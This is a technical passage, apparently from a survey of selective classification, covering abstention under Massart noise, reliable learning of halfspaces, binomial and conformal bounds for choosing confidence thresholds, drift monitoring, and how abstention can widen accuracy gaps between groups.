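All these bounds compare a learner that may abstain with the classifier f\*, which may not. The saving would disappear if the benchmark were Chow's rule, the best abstention rule, with the same penalty for abstaining. For example, suppose an input has η equal to either 1/2 + p − 2ε or 1/2 + p + 2ε. Chow's rule abstains in the first case and answers in the second, and the wrong decision adds 2ε to the expected loss. Zhu and Nowak point out that telling the two cases apart again takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

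The benchmark also becomes weak when the penalty for abstaining is small. If f\* has an error rate of 10% and the penalty is 0.1, a learner can match f\* without any labels by always abstaining. The results are most informative when the penalty is close to 1/2, where abstaining on many inputs adds a lot to the loss.

Even then, the theorems limit only the total Chow risk. Suppose f\* has an error rate of 10%, the penalty for abstaining is 0.49 and ε is negligible. A learner that answers every input with a 10% error rate satisfies the bound, and so does one that abstains on 20% of inputs and answers wrongly on 0.2% of all inputs, for a selective risk of 0.25%. The bound implies that coverage is at least 79.6% and selective risk is at most 10%, so it doesn't guarantee a lower error rate on accepted inputs than f\* has on all inputs.

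If a system must always answer, it can replace each abstention with a coin flip. This raises the expected loss on those inputs from 1/2 − p to 1/2, so the risk grows by p times the abstention rate. With p = 0.01 and an abstention rate of 20%, this adds 0.002, which is 20 times a target ε of 0.0001. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy prove that the excess error after coin flips still falls like 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner may therefore lose the fast rate, but it does little worse than an ordinary learner without the option to abstain.

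More labels can sometimes replace the coin flips. Suppose that any two classifiers in F differ on at most K inputs and that labels have Massart noise with bound ν. The mid-point algorithm then abstains on at most K inputs. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner requests several labels for each of these inputs and takes the majority. For ν = 0.1, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, about 22 labels per input are enough. However, few useful classes have such a bound K, since even two thresholds on a line differ on infinitely many inputs.

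Abstentions are rare under Massart noise if F contains the Bayes classifier. The noise margin is then at least h = 1 − 2ν, so the best answer has an error probability of at most 1/2 − h/2. If p is at most h/4, the risk of abstaining exceeds that of the best answer by at least h/4 on every input, so a learner whose total excess risk is at most ε can abstain on at most 4ε/h of inputs. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove this bound for their active learner, and show that its excess error is at most 2ε when coin flips replace its abstentions. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, it abstains on at most 0.5% of inputs. Under Zhu and Nowak's assumption about η, proper abstention implies that their learner never abstains when p is below h/2, again with high probability.

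In the earlier example with inputs from 0 to 10, ν is 0.45 and h is 0.1. With p = 0.025 and ε = 0.0001, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner abstains on at most 0.4% of inputs. It therefore answers nearly all the inputs from 8 upwards and is wrong on about 45% of them. Abstaining on these inputs would be worse, because each abstention counts as 0.475 of an error.

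## Learning linear classifiers from noisy labels by accepting large-margin points

Finding the linear classifier, or halfspace, with the fewest training errors is computationally hard. A learner can avoid this search by abstaining during training. It fits a halfspace with a loss that is easy to minimize, uses it only on inputs far from its boundary, and fits another halfspace to the remaining inputs.

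The inputs have d features and length at most 1, and they can follow any distribution. The labels are −1 and 1. An unknown halfspace with weight vector w\* gives each input x the label sign(w\*·x), and Massart noise with bound ν then flips some of the labels. Weight vectors have length 1 and boundaries pass through the origin, so |w·x| is the geometric margin of x. The learner must run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, where ε is the extra error it may make.

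A polynomial number of examples is enough to identify a halfspace with nearly the lowest error rate. How hard it is to compute one depends on the noise. Without noise, linear programming finds a halfspace that fits the sample. When every label is equally likely to be flipped, polynomial-time methods have existed since the 1990s. If an adversary chooses which labels to flip, even doing slightly better than random guessing appears intractable.

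Massart noise is equivalent to letting an adversary control each label with probability ν. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first efficient algorithm for it, addressing a question Sloan raised in 1988. Until then, nobody knew an efficient way to reach even a 49% error rate with ν = 1%, even for simple rules that answer 1 if any of certain features is present.

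### Why minimizing one convex loss can fail

The 2019 algorithm uses the LeakyReLU loss, which has a parameter λ between 0 and 1/2. A wrong answer at x adds (1 − λ)·|w·x| to the loss, and a right answer subtracts λ·|w·x|. The loss is convex in w, so gradient descent can minimize it, but the w that minimizes it may be a bad classifier.

Suppose 30% of inputs are at the point (1, 0), the other 70% are at (−0.01, 0.01), and every label is 1. The halfspace with w = (0.6, 0.8) makes no errors. With λ = 0.2, however, the loss is lowest near w = (0.995, 0.10), which misclassifies the second point and so has a 70% error rate. The second point is only 0.009 from that boundary, so misclassifying it adds only 0.005 to the loss, while classifying the first point correctly lowers the loss by 0.060.

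A loss that penalizes errors more heavily can avoid this mistake, but it is then more sensitive to flipped labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues argue that no convex loss avoids both problems. For any decreasing convex loss, they construct data on which the minimizer misclassifies a share min(ν/(8γ), 1/2) of inputs, where γ is the smallest distance of any input from the true boundary. With ν = 0.1 and γ = 0.0125 or less, this is no better than a coin toss. Uniform flips are easier to handle because their average effect on each label is known, so the learner can correct for it. Under Massart noise, the learner has no information about which inputs have the noisier labels.

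Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* that minimizing the hinge loss once can leave excess error that more data won't remove, even when inputs are uniform over a ball. For such inputs, they gave an algorithm that approaches the lowest possible error. It repeatedly retrains on inputs in a narrowing band around its current boundary, whereas the 2019 algorithm leaves inputs near the boundary for later rounds. Their proof for this algorithm covers only flip rates up to about two in a million.

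### Accepting only the far points

Let e(x) be the probability that the answer sign(w·x) is wrong at x. The expected LeakyReLU loss there is

e(x)·(1 − λ)·|w·x| − (1 − e(x))·λ·|w·x| = (e(x) − λ)·|w·x|.

It is negative where the halfspace errs less often than λ, and inputs far from the boundary count for more. If the average loss L(w) is negative, the halfspace must therefore do well on some set of far inputs. To see this, note that |w·x| is the length of the range of thresholds T, starting from 0, that x reaches. The average loss is then

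L(w) = ∫₀¹ E[(e(X) − λ) · 1[|w·X| ≥ T]] dT.

If the integral is negative, its integrand must be negative at some T. Dividing the integrand at that T by the share of inputs with |w·x| ≥ T gives the error rate on those inputs minus λ, so that error rate is below λ. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that, for some such T, accepting the inputs with |w·x| ≥ T keeps at least a share |L(w)|/(2λ) of all inputs, with an error rate of at most λ − |L(w)|/2 on those accepted.

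For example, let λ = 0.2 and suppose inputs lie at two distances from the boundary:

| Share of inputs | Distance from boundary | Error rate | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.027 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.014 |

The average loss is −0.013, although the halfspace is wrong on 31% of all inputs. Any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.9 accepts only the far inputs, which gives 30% coverage and 10% selective risk. The loss alone guarantees only that the learner can accept 3.25% of inputs with an error rate of at most 19.35%.

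The high error rate near the boundary doesn't mean that the labels there are equally noisy. If ν is at most 0.2, the halfspace must be on the wrong side for at least a quarter of the near inputs. A new halfspace trained on them alone may do better, so the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Minimize the LeakyReLU loss, with λ = ν + ε, on the inputs that have no answer yet.
2. On a fresh sample of these inputs, find the threshold T with the lowest error rate among inputs with |w·x| ≥ T, considering only thresholds that accept at least a share γε of them.
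3. Use sign(w·x) as the answer for the accepted inputs and set them aside.
4. Stop when less than a share ε of all inputs remains, and otherwise return to step 1.

The first step can always reach a negative loss. The true halfspace errs at a rate of at most ν on every input, and every input lies at least γ from its boundary, so its loss is at most −γε. The same holds in every later round, because ν limits the flip rate at each input and therefore in any region that remains. If an adversary could choose which labels to flip, it could concentrate the flips in that region, and the argument would fail.

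The result is a decision list of pairs (w, T), which labels a new input using the first pair whose threshold the input reaches. The few inputs that reach no threshold can be labeled arbitrarily, which adds at most about ε to the error rate. The classifier therefore doesn't need to abstain, and its error rate over all inputs is at most ν + ε after rescaling ε by a constant.

The list can be long. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the analysis guarantees only that each round removes 0.05% of the remaining inputs, so getting down to 1% may take about 9,000 rounds. If some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, the algorithm first discards outliers and rescales the rest so that, whatever the boundary's direction, a reasonable share of inputs lies away from it. The number of examples needed then also depends on d and on how many bits describe each input.

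### Reweighting instead of setting inputs aside

Setting inputs aside wastes examples because the last rounds train on a small region, and most new examples fall outside it. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, train on all inputs throughout. They divide the LeakyReLU loss at x by max(|v·x|, γ/2), where v is the weight vector from the previous step. Dividing by |w·x| would leave e(x) − λ, which measures errors directly but is not convex in w. Since v is fixed while w changes, their loss stays convex, and inputs near the current boundary no longer count for less. The lower limit γ/2 stops a few inputs very close to the boundary from dominating.

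Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, independently found a similar method, the Perspectron. It starts at w = 0 and updates w after each example:

w ← w − s · ((1 − 2ν)·sign(w·x) − y) · x / (|w·x| + γ),

where s is the step size. With ν = 0.2, a wrong answer at a given distance moves w four times as far as a right one. Both methods return a single halfspace that answers every input, again with an error rate of at most ν + ε.

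The table compares the number of examples for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list, 2019 | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10 trillion |
| Earlier method with a single halfspace, 2020 | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion |
| Reweighting, 2025 | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |
| Unlimited computing time | 1/(γ²ε) | 10,000 |

The learners in the last row may take exponential time, and they also reach a lower error rate, within ε of the best halfspace's. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite evidence that efficient algorithms need on the order of 1/ε² examples even for uniform flips, so there may be little room to improve how the number of examples depends on ε.

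### How far ν can be from the best error rate

The true halfspace's error rate is the average flip rate, which can be much lower than ν, the upper limit on the flip rate at any input. In the earlier example with inputs from 0 to 10, the average is 13% and ν is 45%. If 1% of inputs have a flip rate of 40% and the rest have clean labels, the true halfspace errs on 0.4% of inputs, but the guarantee allows an error rate of 40%.

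Hardness results suggest that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general. The first such results covered statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the distribution, not individual examples. Most known learning algorithms fit this description. Diakonikolas (2020), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, showed that efficient algorithms of this kind cannot achieve error below a constant times ν. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raised this lower bound to ν, which matches the error of the algorithms above. Their result holds even when nearly all labels are clean and the rest have a flip rate of exactly ν.

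The hard cases hide one direction among many. In every other direction the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Along the hidden one, the inputs of each class differ from a Gaussian, but so subtly that simple averages look the same. Always giving the more common label has an error rate of ν, and doing better would require finding the hidden direction. (These inputs need a curved boundary, which becomes a halfspace once products of the features are added as new features.)

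Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the limit of a constant times ν to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that Learning with Errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard. The problem is to decide whether a list of numbers comes from noisy linear equations with a secret solution or is random. Their proof turns such a list into labelled examples. If there is a secret solution, the labels come from a halfspace with a little Massart noise, and otherwise they are almost independent of the inputs. A learner with error much lower than ν would therefore tell the two cases apart.

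Abstention doesn't avoid this limit. If an efficient learner abstains on a share u of inputs and has selective risk r on the rest, we can turn it into an ordinary classifier by giving all the abstained inputs their most common label. This classifier's error rate is at most (1 − u)r + u/2. In Nasser and Tiegel's hard cases, no statistical query algorithm can achieve an error rate below ν. With ν = 0.2, such an algorithm must therefore abstain on at least 40% of inputs to make no errors on the rest, even though the best halfspace could classify every input with almost no errors.

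Learning is even harder under the Tsybakov noise condition. For any fixed exponent α, the condition allows a tiny share of inputs to have flip rates just below 1/2, so Nasser and Tiegel conclude that efficient statistical query algorithms can do barely better than random guessing.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues improve the guarantee by also assuming that the limit on the flip rate falls with distance from the true boundary in a known way. The error rate is then at most the average limit plus ε. If the limit is 40% for the tenth of inputs nearest the boundary and 5% for the rest, the average is 8.5%. This stronger guarantee requires more examples, on the order of 1/(γ²ε⁴).

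Another option is to assume that the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that many efficient algorithms rely on such assumptions. It studies learners that first test whether the sample supports the assumption and may reject the whole data set if it does not.

### Learning without false positives

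Reliable learning places no limit on label noise but changes the goal. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour introduced it for tasks where one kind of error is much worse than the other, as when a spam filter discards an important message. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, set out its three versions:

- A positive reliable learner wrongly answers 1 on at most a share ε of inputs. Its rate of false negatives is within ε of the lowest among classifiers in F that make no false positives.
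- A negative reliable learner does the same with the two labels exchanged.
- A fully reliable learner may also answer "unknown", which is abstention. It answers wrongly on at most a share ε of inputs. Its abstention rate is within ε of the lowest that any pair of classifiers in F achieves without errors, if the pair abstains wherever its members disagree.

A learner can build the third version from the other two by training one classifier whose predictions of 1 are trustworthy and another whose predictions of −1 are trustworthy, then answering only where they agree.

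Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and labels are always −1 below 4, equally likely to be −1 or 1 from 4 to 7, and always 1 above 7. If F contains all thresholds, the best one without false positives is at 7 and the best one without false negatives is at 4. Predicting only where these two agree covers 70% of inputs without error, while using any single threshold on all inputs gives an error rate of at least 15%. Chow's rule would give the same predictions for any abstention penalty below 1/2.

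Reliable learning, unlike Chow's rule, is useful only when some region has practically clean labels. If 5% of all labels are flipped at random, only a threshold that never predicts 1 avoids false positives. The best error-free pair then abstains on every input, while Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 would still classify 70% of them.

### What reliable learning costs

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour proved that reliable learning is no harder than learning with arbitrary label noise. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) links reliable learning to test data that differ from the training data. It lists practical ways to learn reliably with ordinary methods, such as giving negative examples a large weight in training or answering 1 only where the classifier is most confident.

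Reliable learning is known to be easier for some classes of rules. One such class consists of rules that output 1 if at least one condition in a list holds, where each condition requires one of n yes-or-no features to be present or absent. A positive reliable learner starts with all 2n conditions and deletes every condition that holds in some negative example. The resulting rule has no false positives on the sample and outputs 1 as often as any rule of this kind can without them. The learner doesn't use the positive examples, so noise in them doesn't affect the result. Kanade and Thaler prove that on the order of n/ε² examples are enough, and the running time is polynomial. With arbitrary label noise, the fastest method they cite for the mirror-image rules, which output 1 only if all their conditions hold, takes about 2^√n time.

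They also studied majority rules, which output 1 if most of a chosen set of features are present. Their fully reliable learner takes about 2^√n time, where n is the number of features, while no known method for arbitrary label noise is substantially faster than 2^n. With 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a thousand steps compared with 10³⁰.

The learner fits a polynomial that must be close to −1 or lower on every negative example. On positive examples, it incurs a penalty only where the polynomial is below 1. A polynomial of degree about √n can represent a majority rule in this one-sided way because its value has no upper limit on the positive side. Methods for arbitrary noise need a polynomial close to the correct label on both sides, which requires a higher degree.

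For halfspaces, the comparison is clearest when inputs are Gaussian. Learning with arbitrary label noise then takes about d^(1/ε²) examples and steps, and there is strong evidence that this is necessary. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) reduced the exponent for reliable learning to the order of log(1/α) or log(1/ε), whichever is smaller, where α is the share of inputs on the smaller side of the best halfspace. Ignoring constants, the exponent at ε = 0.1 drops from 100 to at most 2.3. The bound also includes a factor that does not depend on d but can be very large when α and ε are small.

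The gain comes from the negative labels. If the best halfspace makes no false positives, every example with label −1 lies on its negative side, however noisy the other labels on that side are. The algorithm looks for directions in which these examples differ from a Gaussian and moves its boundary in one chosen at random. Since it can't check whether a move helped, it repeats the whole random walk many times. The researchers also show that, for ε below α/2, statistical query algorithms need an exponent of order log(1/α). The method extends to fully reliable learning, because that reduces to the two one-sided versions.

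*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) moves from single halfspaces to intersections of k halfspaces, which output 1 only where all k halfspaces do. Its learner avoids false negatives, with an exponent of order log(k/ε). It also allows non-Gaussian inputs, provided that events rare under a Gaussian remain rare.

A hardness result from April 2026 appears to conflict with these algorithms. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) considers halfspaces with boundaries through the origin, for which α = 1/2. It proves that if Learning with Errors is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm for "positive-reliable learning" gets within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + κ) of the best halfspace, for any κ > 0. The 2024 algorithm reaches that accuracy in polynomial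 time.

The two papers define the task differently. Huang and Juba ask for a halfspace whose positive side has nearly the highest possible share of 1s, and even the best halfspace may make false positives. In their hard cases, 1s make up barely more than 50% of the points on the best halfspace's positive side, so the negative labels are no longer trustworthy. Therefore, if some useful halfspace makes no false positives, learning a halfspace takes much less computation when false positives are forbidden than it does under arbitrary label noise, but that advantage can disappear when even the best halfspace makes some.

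## Choosing a threshold that guarantees an error limit

Most of the guarantees so far cover a whole hypothesis class, and many need very large samples. A designer who already has a trained model and a confidence score only has to choose the threshold, which is easier. A few hundred labelled examples can then be enough to guarantee, for example, that at most 2% of accepted inputs get a wrong answer.

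### From a count of errors to a threshold

The designer runs the model on a calibration set, picks a candidate threshold, and counts the n accepted examples and the k errors among them. If calibration examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, k follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true selective risk. The upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

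Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. For a threshold fixed in advance, b falls below the true selective risk for at most a share δ of calibration sets.

Suppose the model makes no errors on 300 accepted examples, and δ = 0.05. The equation becomes (1 − b)^300 = 0.05, so b is 0.99%. The designer can therefore guarantee a 1% limit with 95% confidence, but not a 0.5% limit. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the usual shortcut of 3/n for samples without errors, which works because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. For a 2% limit, 149 accepted examples without an error are enough, or 236 with one error.

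A stricter threshold leaves fewer accepted examples, which loosens the bound. The table shows this for a calibration set of 10,000 examples when the observed error rate stays at 1%.

| Coverage | Accepted examples | Errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 3% | 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 4.7% |

Raising the threshold helps only if the observed error rate falls fast enough to make up for the smaller sample.

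Trying several thresholds on the same examples requires a correction. If each of 12 bounds has a 5% chance of falling below the true error rate, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 60%. Using δ/12 for each threshold keeps the total chance at or below 5%, but raises the bound for 300 error-free examples from 1.0% to 1.8%. The designer can avoid this correction by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strict to lenient, and stopping at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. The designer then accepts an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

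### The 2017 algorithm for deep networks

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this approach to deep learning. Their algorithm takes a trained network, a confidence score, a target risk r\* and m calibration examples:

1. Sort the examples by score and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the accepted examples and compute the binomial bound, using δ divided by log₂ m (rounded up).
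3. If the bound is below r\*, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time, and return the last threshold with its bound.

With 25,000 examples, the search takes 15 steps. The guarantee applies to the returned bound, not to the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the two can be far apart if the score ranks inputs badly, so the designer has to compare them.

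They tested the algorithm on ImageNet photographs, using half of the 50,000 validation images for calibration and half for testing. The score was the network's largest class probability, and δ was 0.001. In the "top-5" task, an answer counts as right if the true label is among the network's five most probable labels. These are the results for ResNet-50, the better of the two networks:

| Task | Target risk | Test coverage | Test error |
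|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 | 1% | 38.1% | 0.85% |
| Top-5 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| Top-5 | 5% | 88.5% | 4.64% |
| Top-1 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| Top-1 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |

The paper's main claim is that its method can guarantee a 2% top-5 error with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage. The test error is below 2%, but the printed bound of 2.00% does not follow from the paper's formula. On the calibration half, the network accepted about 14,800 images and was wrong on about 269 of them (1.81%), for which the formula gives a bound of about 2.3%. If the true risk were 2%, an error count that low would occur about 5% of the time, not the 0.1% that a 99.9% guarantee requires.

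The proof also assumes that every threshold is fixed in advance, but from the second step onwards the search uses the same labels to choose thresholds. A cautious designer could divide δ by the number of thresholds the search could have reached, here up to 25,000. This raises the bound to about 2.5%, so the stricter correction makes little practical difference with a sample this large.

### Conformal limits and what an average hides

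Conformal risk control replaces the binomial bound with a counting rule. It usually applies to models that answer with a set of labels, where an error means that the set misses the true label. Adding labels to the sets can only reduce errors. The designer enlarges the sets until the number of errors k on n calibration examples satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r\*.

The rule assumes exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the calibration examples and the next input is equally likely. Even if the next input results in an error, there are at most k + 1 errors among the n + 1 examples. The next input is no more likely than any other example to be one of them, so its chance of error is at most r\*.

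This rule can't be applied directly to an abstention threshold, because raising the threshold removes right answers as well as wrong ones and so can increase selective risk. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore first set the threshold to reach a chosen coverage, which requires no labels. They then apply the counting rule to the accepted examples to decide how large the label sets must be.

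The first version, SCRC-T, includes the next input when it sets the abstention threshold, because otherwise that input would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration examples. It therefore has to recalculate for every new input. Its error limit holds on average for exchangeable data. The second version, SCRC-I, sets both thresholds once. Its error limit holds with high probability, but it assumes independent examples and a finite list of candidate thresholds.

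SCRC-I needs wide safety margins. With 10,000 calibration examples, 70% coverage and δ = 0.05, it must allow for an estimation error of about 1.5% of all inputs, even if there is only one candidate for each threshold. A 2% error limit on accepted inputs permits errors on only 1.4% of all inputs, so the method can't certify that limit even with no observed errors. By comparison, if 7,000 accepted examples contain no errors, the binomial upper bound on the error rate among accepted inputs is 0.04%.

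A limit on label sets is also weaker than a limit on single answers. With a 10% limit and 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, SCRC-I's sets averaged about 2.5 labels.

An average guarantee limits the average error rate across all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn, but the designer has only one. With 499 accepted examples and a 2% limit, the counting rule allows nine errors, whereas the binomial bound at 95% confidence allows four. If no two scores are tied, the true error rate under the counting rule exceeds 2% for about 46% of calibration sets and 3% for about 7%. Other sets lead to lower error rates, which keeps the average within the limit, but a hospital that drew one of the unlucky sets would still exceed it.

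### Guaranteeing coverage as well as risk

A classifier can meet a strict error limit by abstaining on almost everything, but it would be useless, so Tan also requires a minimum coverage. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) guarantees both the error limit and the minimum coverage with high probability, along with a lower bound on utility, which is the value of the answers minus the penalty for abstaining.

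To enforce the error limit r\*, the algorithm gives each calibration example a number: 1 − r\* if the model accepts it and is wrong, −r\* if the model accepts it and is right, and 0 if the model abstains. The expected value of this number is at most 0 exactly when selective risk is at most r\*. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the expected value from the observed mean and variance, and allows a pair of thresholds only if this bound is at most 0. The method also works for partial errors, such as the share of a photograph's pixels that a model labels wrongly.

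The guarantee assumes independent examples and a list of candidate threshold pairs that the designer fixes before seeing the calibration data. With 35 pairs and δ = 0.05, it also requires at least about 3,200 examples for a coverage floor of 10% and about 32,000 for a floor of 1%. If no pair passes, the algorithm returns "INFEASIBLE".

Using the variance makes the bound less sensitive to low coverage. If the coverage floor drops to a quarter of its original value, the safety margin roughly doubles, whereas it quadruples for a bound that uses only the range of the loss. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, Yu and Liu certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a range-based method did. On ADE20K, another image set, the range-based method did better by about 4 points.

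For right-or-wrong answers, however, the exact binomial bound needs far fewer examples. With 33,000 calibration examples, 35 pairs and a 5% limit, Yu and Liu's test requires about 610 accepted examples without an error, while the binomial bound requires 128 with δ split over the same 35 pairs. Yu and Liu's test needs more because it also handles partial errors and guarantees coverage and utility.

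### Limits that hold under continuous monitoring

A team that recomputes a 95% bound every week will probably get one that is too low eventually. One simple correction is to use δ/(t(t + 1)) at the t-th check, since these values never add up to more than δ, however long the checks continue. At the 100th check, the corrected bound for 300 accepted examples without errors is 4.0%, compared with 1.0% without the correction. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) extends conformal risk control so that the limit holds with high probability at every moment while the calibration set grows, instead of on average for a set of fixed size.

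*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error rate over a window of recent inputs, so that the bound can follow changes in the data. The system requests labels for a random sample from the window and computes an upper bound that, with high probability, holds at all times simultaneously. The bound requires the sample to be uniformly random but needs no assumption about how the data change. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system abstains and hands inputs to a person until it can restore an earlier model or retrain.

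The bound covers all inputs in the window, including rejected ones, so it works as an alarm but doesn't limit selective risk. In a test on tissue images from several hospitals, with a 20% error limit, the system had no safety violations, compared with 14 for abstention based on confidence alone. The system's operating cost was about 2.5 times as high.

### Why abstention can widen gaps between groups

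The limits on selective risk above all apply to the average over accepted inputs. A selective risk of 2% could mean an error rate of 0.5% on nine tenths of these inputs and 15.5% on the rest. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstention can widen such gaps.

They used five datasets in which some feature usually, but not always, goes with the label. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. The other tasks were to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs, toxicity in online comments, types of bird, and the logical relation between two sentences.

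Jones and colleagues formed one group for each combination of label and feature. They trained neural networks for average accuracy, without group information, and had them abstain when the largest class probability was low. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On the sentence pairs, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points. On the celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the networks abstained more. On the other three, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

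To separate this effect from the groups' different starting accuracies, the researchers built a baseline for each threshold. It kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the classifier did, but chose them at random from all the right and wrong answers at full coverage, regardless of group. The worst group's accuracy was substantially lower with the real classifiers than with this baseline.

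They explain the results through signed confidence, which they call the margin. It equals the confidence score where the model is right and minus the score where it is wrong. At threshold τ, the accepted right answers have a signed confidence of at least τ, and the accepted errors have one of −τ or lower. If F is the cumulative distribution of signed confidence in a group, the group's accuracy among accepted inputs is

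A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

Suppose signed confidence has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of three groups, with different means:

| Mean signed confidence | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Group coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The gap between the first two groups grows from 24 to 27 points, although both improve. In the third group, the model is wrong more often than right, and it tends to assign higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Raising the threshold therefore removes right answers faster than wrong ones.

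Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal. If accuracy is at least 50% at full coverage, it rises with the threshold; otherwise it falls. This fits the results on the celebrity photographs, where the worst group started below 50% accuracy. The theorem does not explain the results on the birds or the chest X-rays, where the worst group started above 50% but its signed confidence had a long tail of confident errors.

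### Separate limits for groups and classes

One remedy is to make accuracy more equal across groups before abstaining. Jones and colleagues retrained their networks to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Accuracy at full coverage became much more similar across groups, and the worst group's accuracy then improved steadily as coverage fell. Small gaps between it and the random comparison remained on two datasets. This training needs a group label for every training example.

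A designer can also compute the binomial bound separately for each group. A group that makes up 2% of 10,000 calibration examples has 200 examples. If the model accepts half of them without an error, the 95% bound on its error rate for that group is still 3%. Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires knowing the group of every new input. A single threshold that meets the limit in all groups avoids that requirement, but it may not exist if some group's accuracy falls as the threshold rises.

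Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, set a separate error limit for each of two classes. Their learner chooses one region of inputs for each class, and each region must contain all but a small share of its class, such as 5%. The classifier answers where an input lies in only one region and abstains where the regions overlap, and the learner makes this overlap as small as possible. (Inputs in neither region get label 0.)

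Each limit applies to errors as a share of all inputs in a class, including those on which the classifier abstains. If it abstains on half of the class, a 5% limit allows up to 10% of its answers for that class to be wrong.

If the examples are independent, then with high probability each class's error rate exceeds its limit by at most a slack that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples from that class. Kalan and colleagues prove that some slack is unavoidable in general. In their counterexample, a classifier can keep both error rates strictly below their limits only by abstaining on every input, even if its designer knows the distribution.

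A randomized rule removes the slack by sometimes expanding a class's region to cover all inputs. With a limit of 5% and a slack of 1%, it does so with probability 1/6, which lowers the bound on the average error rate from 6% to 5%. As defined, the rule makes this choice once, so a particular classifier may still have a 6% error rate. Making the choice separately for each input would bring that classifier's error rate within the limit.

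Kalan and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Lei that estimates label probabilities and applies thresholds to them. With limits of 5% for both classes, the better of their two versions abstained less on each of these datasets:

| Task | Abstention, Lei's method | Abstention, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal disease, 310 patients | 35% | 26% |
| Gamma rays in telescope data | 60% | 43% |
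| Nasal and oral vowels | 56% | 45% |
| Faults in electric motors | 28% | 2% |

On the test data, the new method's average error rates were close to the limits but exceeded them in three of the four tasks, by at most half a percentage point.

Limits for each class don't necessarily protect groups within a class. In the X-ray example, patients with fluid form one class, whether or not they have a chest tube. If 5% of them have no tube, a classifier could miss all of these patients and still meet a 5% limit for the class.

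## Confidence scores in neural networks and the trade-off they achieve

A designer can use a calibration set to check whether a threshold is safe, but the coverage at a safe threshold depends on how well the confidence score ranks the inputs. The designer can compute a score from any trained neural network or train the network to produce one.

### Scores from a trained network

For each input, a network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

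p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

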